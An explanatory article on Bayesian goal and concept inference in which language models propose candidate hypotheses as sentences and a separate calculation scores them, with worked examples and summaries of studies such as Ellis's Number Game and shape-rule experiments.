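# Language models that propose goals and rules for explicit Bayesian scoring

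## Why do Bayesian models of what people want need a list of hypotheses?

Bayesian goal inference is a method for working out what a person wants from what they say and do. A program starts with a set of possible goals and a degree of belief in each, and updates those beliefs as the person speaks and acts. Cognitive scientists have used the method to model how people read one another's intentions, and roboticists have used it to build machines that guess a person's goal and help with it. In most of these programs, the researcher writes down the possible goals beforehand. In some newer ones, a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies to prompts) writes the possible goals, and a separate calculation determines how strongly to believe each one.

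A manager might ask an assistant program to "sort out the report". She may want it to tidy the layout, fill in the missing figures, or do something else. The program can't tell which from her words alone, and a wrong guess could waste her afternoon or overwrite her work.

### Bayes' rule in numbers

The calculation rests on Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability. A hypothesis is one candidate explanation of the evidence, and the hypothesis space is the set of all hypotheses the program is able to consider. Each hypothesis has a prior, which is how probable it is before the evidence comes in, and a likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Multiplying the two, and dividing by the sum of the same product over every hypothesis in the space, gives the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence:

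P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) × P(h′)

Here h is the hypothesis, d is the evidence, and the sum runs over every h′ in the space.

Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, illustrates Bayes' rule with two bags of jellybeans. Bag A holds one black bean, one red and two yellow. Bag B holds two yellow beans. A friend who likes both bags equally, so that each has a prior of 0.5, pulls a yellow bean out of one of them. The likelihood of drawing yellow is 0.5 for bag A and 1 for bag B. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.25 and 0.5, so the posterior for bag B is 0.5/0.75, or 66.7%. If the friend puts the bean back and draws yellow twice more, the likelihood for bag A falls to 0.125 and the posterior for bag B rises to 88.9%, though bag A is still possible.

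The sum in the denominator makes the posteriors add up to one. *A tutorial introduction to Bayesian models of cognitive development* (Perfors, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2010) calls this the "law of conservation of belief". The total amount of belief is fixed, and evidence only moves it from one part of the hypothesis space to another. Suppose the friend drew from a third bag, full of yellow beans, that nobody had listed. The program would still report 88.9% for bag B. A green bean would break the calculation, because both likelihoods would be zero and the formula would divide zero by zero. Yellow beans cause no such error, so nobody would notice that a bag was missing from the list.

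### A person's actions as evidence

The same arithmetic works on people if goals take the place of bags. Researchers call this inverse planning, which means inferring a person's goal from how sensible each possible goal would make their actions. Suppose the assistant program gives "tidy the layout" a prior of 0.7 and "fill in the figures" a prior of 0.3, because the manager usually complains about layout. Her phrase fits both goals equally well, so it doesn't change their probabilities. But ten minutes earlier she opened the budget spreadsheet, which (to invent some numbers) she would do one time in ten if she wanted the layout tidied and six times in ten if she wanted the figures filled in. Multiplying each prior by the matching likelihood gives 0.07 for layout and 0.18 for figures, so the probability of "fill in the figures" rises to 72%.

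Those likelihoods need a source, and the usual one is a model of people as roughly rational. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat a wide range of human signals as choices from a set of options, where the probability of an option grows exponentially with how well it serves the person's goal:

P(choice | goal) ∝ exp(β × reward of that choice under the goal)

β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If one of two options is worth one unit more than the other, a person with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time and a person with β = 5 picks it 99% of the time. With β = 0 the person chooses at random, so every goal makes every choice equally likely, and observing the choices doesn't change beliefs about the person's goal.

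A demonstration fits this scheme easily, as a choice among all the ways the person could have done the task. Other signals take more interpretation. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the choice is evidence that they preferred stopping to whatever the robot was about to do. A push on a robot's arm is a choice among all possible pushes. A command is a choice among things the person could have said, so it is evidence about a goal as well as an order. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, showed that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot that infers and serves their underlying preferences can always do better than one that follows the literal order. They also found that the first robot's performance drops when it has the wrong model of what people care about or how rational they are.

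*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that infers a person's goal from their commands and actions. The person is in a puzzle of locked doors and coloured keys and wants one of four gems. In one puzzle, the person asks for a red key and there are three. The program plans a route to each gem, works out how probable the person's steps and words would be on each route, and infers that the person needs the key that leads to the yellow gem. Over 30 puzzles, it gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.55 using only the words and 0.31 using only the actions. Human participants averaged 0.67. A language model estimated how likely a given wording was for a given plan, but the designers supplied the four possible goals.

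### The assistance game

The assistance game is the standard formal model of a machine that infers a person's goal and uses what it learns to help them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined it as a game between a human and a robot. The game has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, and a rule for how the actions change the world. It also has a reward that depends on a hidden parameter θ (theta), a set Θ of the values θ may take, and a prior over those values. Both players know the prior, but only the human sees θ. Both receive the human's reward, so the robot gains by learning θ and the human gains by teaching the robot.

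In their small example, a human wants paperclips and staples in some proportion. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ anywhere between 0 and 1. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. If θ = 0.51, a human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips. A robot that began by treating all values of θ as equally likely would then infer that θ is above a half, with an average of 0.75, and make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9 to the human. If the human instead makes one of each, giving up 0.02 of immediate reward, the robot infers that the two are about equally good and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human therefore does better by choosing items partly to teach the robot.

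The definition of the game includes Θ, the set of possible goals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an optimal robot needs to track only the state of the world and its own belief about the goal θ. The planning problem still has one hidden state for each combination of world state and θ, so every extra goal makes it bigger. Ten years later, Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, still describe computing optimal strategies during the interaction as intractable in general. Their contribution is a special class of games in which the robot can resolve its uncertainty about the goal in a single step.

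### Who writes the list

In these systems, the designer has to supply Θ, the set of hypotheses. One reason is that the sum in Bayes' rule runs over all of Θ. The other is the likelihood. To judge how well an action serves a goal, the program needs that goal in a form it can compute with, such as a target state for a planner or a cost function. A robot can't weigh the possibility that its owner wants it to handle fragile things gently unless its code contains some measure of fragility.

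Perfors argues that all learners, not only Bayesian models, are limited to a predefined space of hypotheses. A learner has a latent hypothesis space, which is everything it could represent, and an explicit one, which is the hypotheses it is currently evaluating. She compares the latent space to everything a typewriter with endless paper could type. It includes *The Tempest*, even if nobody has typed it, but not a poem in Russian, which needs letters the typewriter lacks. A learner that adds new hypotheses by some rule is still limited, because the rule itself defines a larger latent space that was there from the start. The argument holds up as philosophy, but an engineer still has to decide what the model can represent.

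Choosing the hypotheses in advance is especially hard when people express their goals in ordinary language. According to *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026), a comparison of methods for recognising what a speaker intends, hand-specified goal spaces prevent Bayesian methods from being applied to open-ended instructions. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) describe a shopper who asks for cake ingredients, then specifies a vanilla cake for twelve, then adds that it must contain no dairy. Nobody could have listed every such goal before the conversation began, so they propose a version of the assistance game whose set of goals can grow.

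A model is misspecified when its designer leaves the true hypothesis out of the hypothesis space or assumes the wrong link from hypothesis to evidence. Suppose the manager actually wanted a one-page version of the report for the board, and opened the spreadsheet to pick out the headline numbers. Her goal is not on the program's list of two, but the program is still 72% sure that she wants it to fill in the figures.

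### A robot arm with a missing feature

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) measured this failure on a real robot arm with seven joints that carries a cup to a table. The robot scores each possible movement by a weighted sum of features, such as the distance between the cup and the table, and the weights represent the person's preferences. When someone pushes the arm, the robot compares the features of the pushed path with those of its planned path and adjusts the weights to favour the change.

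In one example, a person pushed a robot's arm to keep a cup upright. The robot's model had a weight for distance to the table but none for the cup's angle. The pushes also happened to change the cup's height, so the robot changed its weight on distance to the table, although the person had expressed no preference about that distance. The arm's path began to oscillate.

To fix this, they estimated β from each push instead of treating it as a constant. The robot computes the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features it models, and compares it with the actual push. Someone who wants the cup lower will push roughly straight down, so the two pushes are close and the estimate of β is high. If someone twists the cup upright, much of their effort doesn't change its height, so the estimate is low. Using earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew, the robot converts the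 estimate into a probability that its features explain the push. The lower this probability, the less the robot updates its weights, and at zero it leaves them unchanged.

Twelve people then corrected the arm under both methods. When their corrections concerned something the robot had no feature for, the estimated-β method ended significantly closer to the behaviour they were trying to teach (p = 0.001). When the robot did have the relevant feature, there was no significant difference. Participants also reported less unwanted learning, though they did not rate the robot significantly better at completing the task or at understanding them. That is about what one would expect, since estimating β keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but can't teach it the right one while the cup's angle is missing from the list.

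A robot can also become confident in a wrong hypothesis when the right one is missing from its list. In a separate test, people guided the arm through the whole movement while keeping the cup away from their own bodies. The robot's hypotheses were 19 different weightings of three features, which were efficiency, distance to the table and distance to a laptop. None of these features involved the person's body, and in the first version of the test the robot correctly ended up with low confidence in all 19 hypotheses. From a different starting position, some people's movements happened to avoid the laptop as well. Given one of those movements, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person was protecting the laptop, the same kind of error as with the unlisted bag of yellow beans.

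Inference also suffered when the robot had the wrong model of how people act on their goals. When the task was to keep the cup close to the table, most people lowered it gradually, but the robot's formula implied dropping it to table height at once and sliding it along. The right feature was on the list, but a single demonstration looked like noise, and the robot recovered the goal only from all twelve together. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing hypothesis from a mistaken model of how people act. They also expect detection to get harder as the hypothesis space grows, because a wrong hypothesis is then more likely to fit.

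### A short list or an unsearchable one

A longer list of hypotheses would leave out less, but it would also make inference harder. Ellis (2023) explains in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* that learning a wide range of concepts takes an expressive hypothesis space, and that inference over such a space takes a great deal of computation. Earlier researchers often wrote hypotheses as small programs in a purpose-built language. Even after restricting the language, they needed specialised search methods or enormous amounts of computation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use a method that checks every goal in turn, and they expect it to break down once there are too many goals, plans and commands to go through.

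The size of a hypothesis space doesn't by itself determine whether a Bayesian model can use it. *AssistanceZero* (2025) concerns assistance games with roughly 10^400 possible reward parameters. These are far too many to check one by one, but they form a structured space within a single test environment. Nobody has a similarly structured space for everything a manager might mean by "sort out the report".

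Ellis describes a two-part design for learning concepts, which others have since applied to goals. A language model, the proposer, reads the evidence and writes a modest number of hypotheses as ordinary sentences. An explicit model, the scorer, then gives each hypothesis a prior and a likelihood and combines them into a posterior.

A simpler system would have a language model choose an action directly from the request, without listing hypotheses about what the person wants. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) includes such a system as a baseline. The model receives the user's stated preferences and the valid moves, then picks the robot's next move without an internal belief about goals. This takes little computation, but the system keeps no record of other ways to interpret the request, so it has no beliefs to revise when the user's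 later actions suggest a different goal.

Evidence on how much the explicit calculation helps is mixed. In the key-and-gem puzzles, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, the rules and a picture of the final position. It gave the true gem a probability of 0.29, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing among four gems. In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had newer models name a person's goal at each step so that a helper could assist. In a grid world, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash produced no speed-up, because their guesses kept changing and so the helper kept changing direction. In a simulated household, the same two models made the person 9.4% and 17.7% faster. Zhang and colleagues also trained several small models by rewarding them for goals that an explicit scorer rated as probable. One of these produced a 24.5% speed-up in the grid world,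 and a different one produced a 19.1% speed-up in the household. The researchers left out systems that do the scoring during the task because they were too slow.

For the manager's request, a proposer can write "she wants a one-page version for the board" even if no programmer thought of it. In the typewriter comparison, the latent space now includes nearly anything a person could put into words. The explicit space is still only the few dozen or few hundred sentences the model happens to write, and the posterior sums to one over those. Coverage, meaning whether the right hypothesis is among the candidates, now depends on the language model. This design may fix the weakness of the fixed list, or it may move that weakness into the model that now writes the list.

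## How does a list of guesses become a posterior?

Suppose the manager gives a slightly fuller request, "sort out the report before the meeting", and a language model proposes four intents. She may want the program to proofread the report, shorten it, update its figures or print copies. The scorer gives these intents priors of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so proofreading is the most likely intent so far. Then she pastes a block of new sales figures into the conversation.

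The scorer now needs a likelihood for each intent, which is the probability that she would paste in sales figures if she had that intent. The likelihood is 0.6 if she wants the figures updated, 0.05 if she wants proofreading, 0.05 if she wants a shorter report, and 0.02 if she wants printed copies. These numbers are invented, but the real systems use the same arithmetic.

| Intent | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
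|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofread | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.13 |
| Shorten | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.10 |
| Update the figures | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.120 | 0.76 |
| Print copies | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.157 | 1 |

Dividing each product by the total, 0.157, gives the last column. "Update the figures" began with half the probability of "proofread" and ends with six times as much, because the pasted figures are twelve times as probable under it. The likelihoods don't have to add up to one, since each is conditional on a different intent. Only their ratios affect the posteriors, so halving all four would leave the posteriors the same.

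The program can also keep using the less likely intents. To decide whether to change the report's wording, it can add the posteriors of proofreading and shortening, the two intents that call for changes. The sum is a 22% chance that she wants the wording changed, so leaving it alone is the better choice.

### Weighing what a language model happens to write

Ellis's system, which learns concepts from examples, turns guesses into a posterior in the same way. A concept C is an English sentence, such as "the number is a power of two", and X is the set of examples. To predict whether a new item belongs to the concept, the system adds up the posteriors of the sentences that are true of the item, as the assistant did for the two intents that change the wording.

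In principle, that sum runs over every possible sentence, and there are infinitely many, so the system sums over only the tens or hundreds that the language model proposes. The proposal distribution, q(C | X), gives the probability that the language model writes sentence C after seeing the examples X. If the proposed sentences hold most of the posterior probability, the short sum comes close to the infinite one.

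The language model writes some sentences far more often than their posteriors warrant, and others less often. The standard correction is importance sampling, which means drawing candidates from a convenient distribution and reweighting them to represent the one wanted. Each draw gets this weight:

w(C) = P(C) × P(X | C) / q(C | X)

The numerator is the prior times the likelihood, as before. The denominator corrects for the language model's tendency to generate some sentences more often than others, so a sentence doesn't get extra weight just because the model is likely to generate it.

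To see what the division does, suppose the assistant's language model writes "proofread" with probability 0.5, "shorten" with probability 0.3, and "update the figures" and "print copies" with probability 0.1 each. Over ten tries it writes "proofread" five times, "shorten" three times and the others once each. Each "proofread" gets a weight of 0.020/0.5 = 0.04, so the five together come to 0.2. The three copies of "shorten" come to 0.15. The single "update the figures" gets 0.12/0.1 = 1.2, and "print copies" gets 0.02. The total is 1.57, and "update the figures" has 76% of it, as in the table. If the program skipped the division but kept all ten draws, "update the figures" would drop to 45% and "proofread" would rise to 37%, because the language model wrote "proofread" five times.

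Importance sampling requires knowing q, but GPT-4, the OpenAI model that wrote some of Ellis's hypotheses, does not provide the probabilities of its sentences. As a shortcut, Ellis removes duplicate sentences and weights each remaining one by prior times likelihood, without dividing by q. In the report example, this leaves four intents with the weights in the table.

The shortcut changes what the calculation estimates. Under importance sampling, the answer depends on how often the language model writes each sentence. If "update the figures" had come up twice in ten tries and "proofread" four times, its share would have been 88% instead of 76%. Under the shortcut, its share would still be 76%, because each sentence counts once however often it appears.

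But large weights also have a purpose in importance sampling. When the program draws a sentence that the language model rarely writes, a large weight lets it stand in for similar sentences that weren't drawn. Under the shortcut, the sentence represents only itself, because the shortcut applies Bayes' rule as though the proposed sentences were the only possible ones. Suppose the manager's request had hundreds of unusual readings, each improbable but together quite likely. A short list would contain only a few of them, so the shortcut would give the whole group too little probability.

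Ellis compared the two methods using Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, whose probabilities were available. With 100 proposals, the shortcut matched human judgments about numbers slightly better than importance sampling did. The test did not measure how close either method came to the exact posterior.

Neither method can give weight to a sentence that the language model never proposes. If the model has a 0.1 probability of proposing "update the figures" on each try, there is a 35% chance that the sentence won't appear in ten tries. Without it, the assistant would be 54% sure that the manager wanted proofreading.

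### The Number Game

Ellis's first test was the Number Game, which Tenenbaum used in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* to study how people generalise from a few examples. Participants imagine a short computer program that accepts some numbers from 1 to 100 and rejects the rest. They see one or more numbers that the program accepts and rate how likely it is to accept others.

After seeing only 16, Tenenbaum's eight participants gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, slightly higher for numbers like 8 and 17. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated nearly every number close to 0 or 1, depending on whether it was a power of two. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, they accepted numbers near those and were less willing to accept numbers further away. Since 16, 8, 2 and 64 are also all even, logic alone didn't require participants to choose powers of two.

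Tenenbaum's explanation rests on the likelihood. Suppose the examples are random draws from the set of numbers that the program accepts. If the set has 50 members, each has a 1 in 50 chance of coming up, and if it has 7, each has a 1 in 7 chance. The likelihood of n examples is therefore

P(X | h) = (1 / size of h)ⁿ

when h contains all of them, and zero otherwise. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle, since smaller sets get higher likelihoods as long as they include every example.

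There are seven powers of two up to 100 (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64) and 50 even numbers. The example 16 is therefore about 7 times (50/7) as probable under "powers of two" as under "even numbers". With four examples, all powers of two, the ratio grows to (50/7)⁴, or about 2,600, because four powers of two in a row would be unlikely if the program accepted every even number. "Even numbers" would need a prior about 2,600 times as large to have the same posterior probability.

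Tenenbaum's hypothesis space has 5,083 sets. Of these, 5,050 are intervals, one for each run of consecutive numbers between 1 and 100. The rest are mathematical sets such as primes, squares, multiples of small numbers and numbers ending in the same digit. He acknowledged that the list captures only a fraction of the hypotheses people might bring to the game. He chose which kinds to include by looking at how people judge the similarity of the digits 0 to 9. Those judgments suggested shared mathematical properties and closeness in size.

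Ellis replaced this list with sentences from Codex. The prompt gives four sample concepts, such as "The number is between 30 and 45", then the numbers in the current puzzle, and ends with "The number is" for Codex to complete. Codex also translates each completed sentence into a short Python program. Running that program on the numbers from 1 to 100 shows which ones the concept includes and how many there are.

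Ellis's likelihood allows for mistakes:

P(X | C) = (1 − ε) × (1 / size of C) + ε × (1/100)

for each example inside the concept, and just ε/100 for an example outside it. Here ε (epsilon) is the chance that an example is a random number with no connection to the concept. With ε = 0.1, the advantage of "powers of two" over "even numbers" after 16, 8, 2 and 64 falls from about 2,600 to about 2,200. If the next example is 15, it multiplies both likelihoods by 0.001, and "powers of two" keeps its lead.

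The noise term keeps an example that every hypothesis rules out, like the green jellybean, from breaking the calculation. It also removes a warning sign, because when every hypothesis on the list is wrong, the program treats the example that doesn't fit as noise.

### One best sentence or all of them

Searching through sentences to solve a problem that isn't about language is older than GPT-4. Andreas, Klein and Levine (*Learning with Latent Language*, 2017) called this latent language because the sentences are an internal step between the examples and the answer. They trained two small neural networks on tasks that came with written descriptions. One learned to apply a description, for instance by judging whether a picture matches "a blue shape near a yellow triangle". The other learned to write a description from examples. For a new task, the second network wrote 10 or 100 descriptions,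 the first network tried each one on the examples, and the system kept the description with the fewest errors.

In one task, the system saw four pictures that shared a property and had to decide whether a fifth had it too. It was right 70% of the time, compared with 64% for the best alternative that learned directly from examples. In another, it had to work out a rule for editing words from five examples and apply it to a sixth. It got 76% right, compared with 62% for the best such alternative. Accuracy improved when the system wrote more descriptions, rising on the validation set for word editing from 66% with a single description to 80% with the best of 100.

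This system already proposes descriptions and checks each one against the evidence. But it has no separate prior for weighing them, and it keeps only the winner. For the manager's request, it would act on "update the figures" as if that were certain. Ellis added a prior and kept the whole posterior.

Tenenbaum's experiment suggests how much it matters to keep the whole posterior. He compared the full calculation with two simpler versions, measuring how well each matched people's ratings by R², the share of the variation in the ratings that a model accounts for. The full calculation scored 0.91. A version that averaged over the hypotheses but ignored their sizes scored 0.74, and one that kept only the smallest set containing all the examples scored 0.47. Keeping only the smallest set works well after the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64, when one hypothesis dominates, but it fails after a single example,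 when many hypotheses are still plausible.

Language models answering without an explicit calculation can fail in the same place. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, gave the Number Game to o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, using 255 sets of examples and asking about every number from 1 to 100. After one example, o1-mini mostly accepted only that number, while people and a Bayesian model like Tenenbaum's generalised to others. On a scale from 0 (identical answers) to 1 (completely different answers), people's answers differed from the Bayesian model's by 0.36 and from o1-mini's by 0.56.

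The model that best described o1-mini had no prior and chose the hypothesis with the highest likelihood. After a single example, 43, that hypothesis is the interval containing only 43, because it must produce 43. A learner that uses only likelihood will therefore accept 43 and reject every other number. This maximum-likelihood model was the worst of those tested at describing people. Bazigaran and Sohn also tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-8B, whose answers had less structure than o1-mini's. These language models are all older, and the results may not hold for current ones.

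### How well a hundred guesses match people

Ellis tested his system on the ratings that Tenenbaum had collected from eight people, averaged for each test number. With 50 to 100 proposals and a prior taken directly from a small language model, the system matched the ratings reasonably well. When Ellis tuned the prior on human ratings, it matched them very closely. The original model used more than 5,000 hypotheses. Since 50 to 100 proposals were enough to describe the average of eight people, Ellis suggests that each person may need only a couple of dozen.

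Several comparisons show which parts of the design matter. When Codex proposed number concepts without seeing the examples, the model fit people's answers poorly, because there are too many possible concepts to guess the right one. The fit was also significantly worse when the hypotheses were Python programs instead of English sentences, even after Ellis tuned the prior for programs too. DreamCoder, an earlier system that builds hypotheses from a small set of programming operations, also matched people less well, although it considered about 10,000 hypotheses per puzzle. GPT-4 on its own, answering yes or no to each test number, gave answers quite unlike people's, though that isn't necessarily a mistake, since the Number Game has no correct answer.

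Ellis also replaced Codex with LLaMA2 70B, a presumably weaker model with open weights. It translated sentences into programs as well as Codex did. When it proposed the hypotheses, the fit was worse than with Codex if it wrote few, but nearly as good if it wrote many. A weaker proposer can therefore partly compensate by making more guesses, but only if it sometimes writes the right sentence.

The close fit should be treated with some caution because the tuned system has about 400 adjustable parameters, nearly all in the prior, and the Number Game data cover just eight sets of examples. Ellis tested each prediction on a rating left out of the fitting, but the fitting included other ratings for the same examples. This tests whether the system can predict missing ratings for familiar examples more than whether it can handle new sets of examples.

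Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, predicted people's answers without having a language model propose hypotheses. They trained a neural network to imitate Tenenbaum's hand-built Bayesian model and then trained it further on people's answers. On 51 sets of examples that the network had not seen, its predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with people's answers, compared with 0.66 for the Bayesian model. After the examples 66 and 78, the Bayesian model gave "multiples of 6" a probability of 0.53, but people mostly passed over that idea and favoured even numbers.

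Given the examples 8, 80 and 48, the Bayesian model gave 89% probability to "multiples of 8". People also accepted numbers ending in 8 and all the numbers in the eighties, and the trained network failed to predict the eighties. "Numbers with an 8 in them" would explain both and is easy to put into words, but Tenenbaum's list does not include that kind of hypothesis. The network makes predictions without any list of hypotheses, so Lake and colleagues had to fit a separate analysis afterwards to find out which hypotheses its answers resembled.

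### Rules about coloured shapes

The Number Game involves only simple sets, so Ellis turned to a harder task with right answers, from *The Logical Primitives of Thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2016). In that study, 1,596 people online tried to work out the meaning of "wudsy", a word in an alien language. They saw sets of one to five shapes, which varied in size and colour, and marked the shapes they thought were wudsy. After each set they saw the correct answers and moved on to the next, with the earlier sets still on the screen. Each concept took 25 sets.

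Some rules concerned one shape at a time, such as "circle and blue". Others compared shapes, such as "the unique largest blue object", so the same shape could be wudsy in one set and not in the next. Participants were right 78% of the time, compared with 56% for guessing. Piantadosi and colleagues report 108 concepts, while Ellis, using their data, reports 112.

After each set, GPT-4 read the labelled sets so far in Ellis's system and proposed ten lists of ten rules. The scorer weighed all the rules proposed up to that point, counting recent sets more than earlier ones to imitate forgetting. Ellis ran the first 15 of the 25 sets, by which time people had done most of their learning.

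With 100 proposals per set and a prior tuned on human answers, the system accounted for 81% of the variation in people's responses (R² = 0.81) on sequences of sets not used for tuning. Its accuracy was within 3% of people's. GPT-4 answering directly was less accurate and matched people's responses much less closely. When Ellis tuned the system to be slightly more accurate than people, it matched their responses less closely.

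The other comparison was with a strong program-learning system that builds rules from 28 logical operations and shape descriptions, chosen for these concepts by the researcher who made the wudsy dataset. The system started from a rule, made random changes to it and tended to keep the ones that improved the score. It tried about a million changes per set for each sequence, or roughly a billion steps in total in Ellis's summary and about five billion in the appendix, and kept around 45,000 distinct rules. It still matched people somewhat less well than GPT-4 did with a hundred guesses per set.

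The number of steps exaggerates the difference in effort, because generating one GPT-4 sentence takes far more computation than making one random change to a rule. Other features of the comparison favoured the program-learning system. Its pool of rules drew on sets that a participant had yet to see and on other people's sequences, which a person could not have done. Ellis therefore treats the pool as a reasonable list of rules that someone might consider, rather than as a model of how anyone thinks.

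GPT-4 also had some help from its prompts. The main one contained worked examples of rules that compare shapes, and Ellis used a different prompt for the simpler rules. Using the main prompt for everything lowered R² only from 0.81 to 0.80, but Ellis did not report a test with no worked examples.

Writing hypotheses as sentences lets a researcher read them. When the rule was that a shape had to be blue and the largest in its set, both the people and the system seem to have learned "the largest blue shape" instead. The sentence with the highest posterior showed how people might have gone wrong.

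Piantadosi and colleagues report some evidence that people do not represent rules in ordinary language. When they asked participants to describe the rule in words, many gave ambiguous answers. People learning "the unique tallest" and people learning "one of the tallest" both wrote "tallest", though the rules differ when two shapes tie. Ellis's system avoids this ambiguity by translating each sentence into a program, which has to treat a tie one way or the other. The evidence still counts against sentences as an account of human thought, but a system that only has to work out the right rule can use them anyway.

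### Newer versions of the design

Codex, GPT-4 and LLaMA2 date from 2023 or earlier, and much stronger models now exist. Ellis's comparison with GPT-4 alone shows only what that model could do without the explicit calculation. But a stronger model isn't necessarily a better proposer. Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, still used mainly GPT-4 and deliberately avoided reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They argue that such training rewards a single correct answer, whereas a proposer has to supply many plausible ones, but they did not test a reasoning model as the proposer.

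Each hypothesis combines a sentence with a Python program. In one experiment, the system had to work out 250 rules for transforming lists of numbers, which an earlier study had taught to people. With five proposals, it predicted which rules people would find hard far better than a hand-built search that considered up to 500,000 programs. It did better when it revised its hypotheses after each example than when it processed all the examples at once by importance sampling.

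*Wild Guesses and Mild Guesses in Active Concept Learning* (2026) also follows Ellis in using a language model to propose hypotheses. The language model writes programs, and the system discards any that don't run or that contradict the examples, then weighs the rest. When too few distinct hypotheses carry most of the weight, the system prompts the language model for more. The quality of these new proposals depends strongly on whether the language model handles that kind of example reliably. Piriyakulkij and colleagues describe a similar limit in their system, which cannot learn a concept that the language model doesn't already understand.

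## Where do the prior and the likelihood come from when a hypothesis is a sentence?

The manager's example used invented priors and likelihoods. A working system needs both for every sentence the proposer writes, including sentences no programmer expected, so its designers have to choose rules for computing them.

### Priors for sentences

One way to set the prior is to use the probability that a language model would write the sentence. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens gives the probability of the whole sentence. Ellis computed one version of the prior this way, using CodeGen, an open model with 350 million parameters. This prior favours short sentences, because each extra token multiplies the total by a number below one. It also favours phrases that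 people commonly write, so "powers of two" should get a higher prior than "97 and 16".

This probability depends on the wording as well as the idea. "Update the figures" and "bring the numbers in the report up to date" express the same intent, but the longer sentence would probably get a much lower prior. For the rules about coloured shapes, Ellis found the untuned prior "highly sensitive to syntax", possibly because people can phrase complicated rules in more ways. The tuned prior uses 384 numbers that a separate model computes from each sentence, and sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers.

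Piriyakulkij and colleagues base their prior only on the number of words in the hypothesis. For number concepts, it is proportional to e^(−number of words), so each extra word divides it by about 2.7. For Zendo, a game in which players discover a hidden rule by building arrangements of coloured shapes, the prior is one over the square of the word count, which penalises long sentences less.

The length penalty keeps contrived rules from scoring highest. For the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64, "powers of two except 32" covers six numbers and "powers of two" covers seven, so the rule with the exception makes the examples (7/6)⁴, or 1.9 times, as probable. But it is two words longer, which divides its prior by 7.4, so the simpler rule ends up four times as probable. However, the penalty depends on a rule's wording, not on the set it describes. "Numbers with a single 1 in binary" also means the powers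 of two, but its prior is 55 times lower because it takes seven words instead of three.

A system can also draw hypotheses from a language model without computing a prior. In *Verbalized Particle Posterior*, Zhang, Lian and Li (2026) have a language model write several rules for a set of data, using different settings for how varied its output is, and treat the rules as samples from the prior. The model's tendency to write a rule thus takes the place of a computed prior probability. The model then suggests revisions, and the system accepts or rejects each one by comparing how well the old and new rules fit some of the data.

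The standard version of this procedure, Metropolis–Hastings, would also compare the priors of the two rules and the chances of proposing each from the other. Zhang, Lian and Li leave out both comparisons because they cannot compute the probabilities, and they say the resulting procedure only approximately targets the posterior. Once revision starts, the only check on long or contrived rules is the language model's tendency not to propose them.

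Weighting rules by their likelihood still helped a lot. In one task, where the hidden rule was whether a number's digits had an even sum, this method was 100% accurate on every run. Five independently trained rules with equal votes averaged 67.2%, because the wrong rules often outvoted the right ones.

### One hypothesis in many wordings

Suppose the proposer writes "proofread", "fix the typos" and "correct the mistakes" for the manager's request. If the scorer gives each of them the prior of 0.4 and the likelihood of 0.05 that "proofread" had before, together they count three times as much as "proofread" did. The posterior of "update the figures" then falls from 76% to 61%, though there is no new evidence about the manager. Removing exact duplicates doesn't help, because the three sentences are worded differently.

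A prior taken from a language model can cause the opposite problem. Suppose the model gives probability 0.2 to a single wording of "shorten" and 0.06 to each of five wordings of "proofread". Proofreading is the more probable intent, at 0.3, but a system that compared single sentences would rank shortening first.

The remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the wordings of each hypothesis. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, do this for computer programs. Their system tries to recover a hidden Python function from examples of its inputs and outputs, and can ask for the output on further inputs of its choice. A language model assigns probabilities to pieces of code, but two different pieces may do the same thing. The system therefore runs every candidate on a fixed sample of inputs, groups the candidates whose outputs all match, and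 adds up the weights in each group. If the sample is small, programs that differ on other inputs end up in the same group. With up to 256 inputs, the system settled on the right group less often, but when it did, its answer was more reliable.

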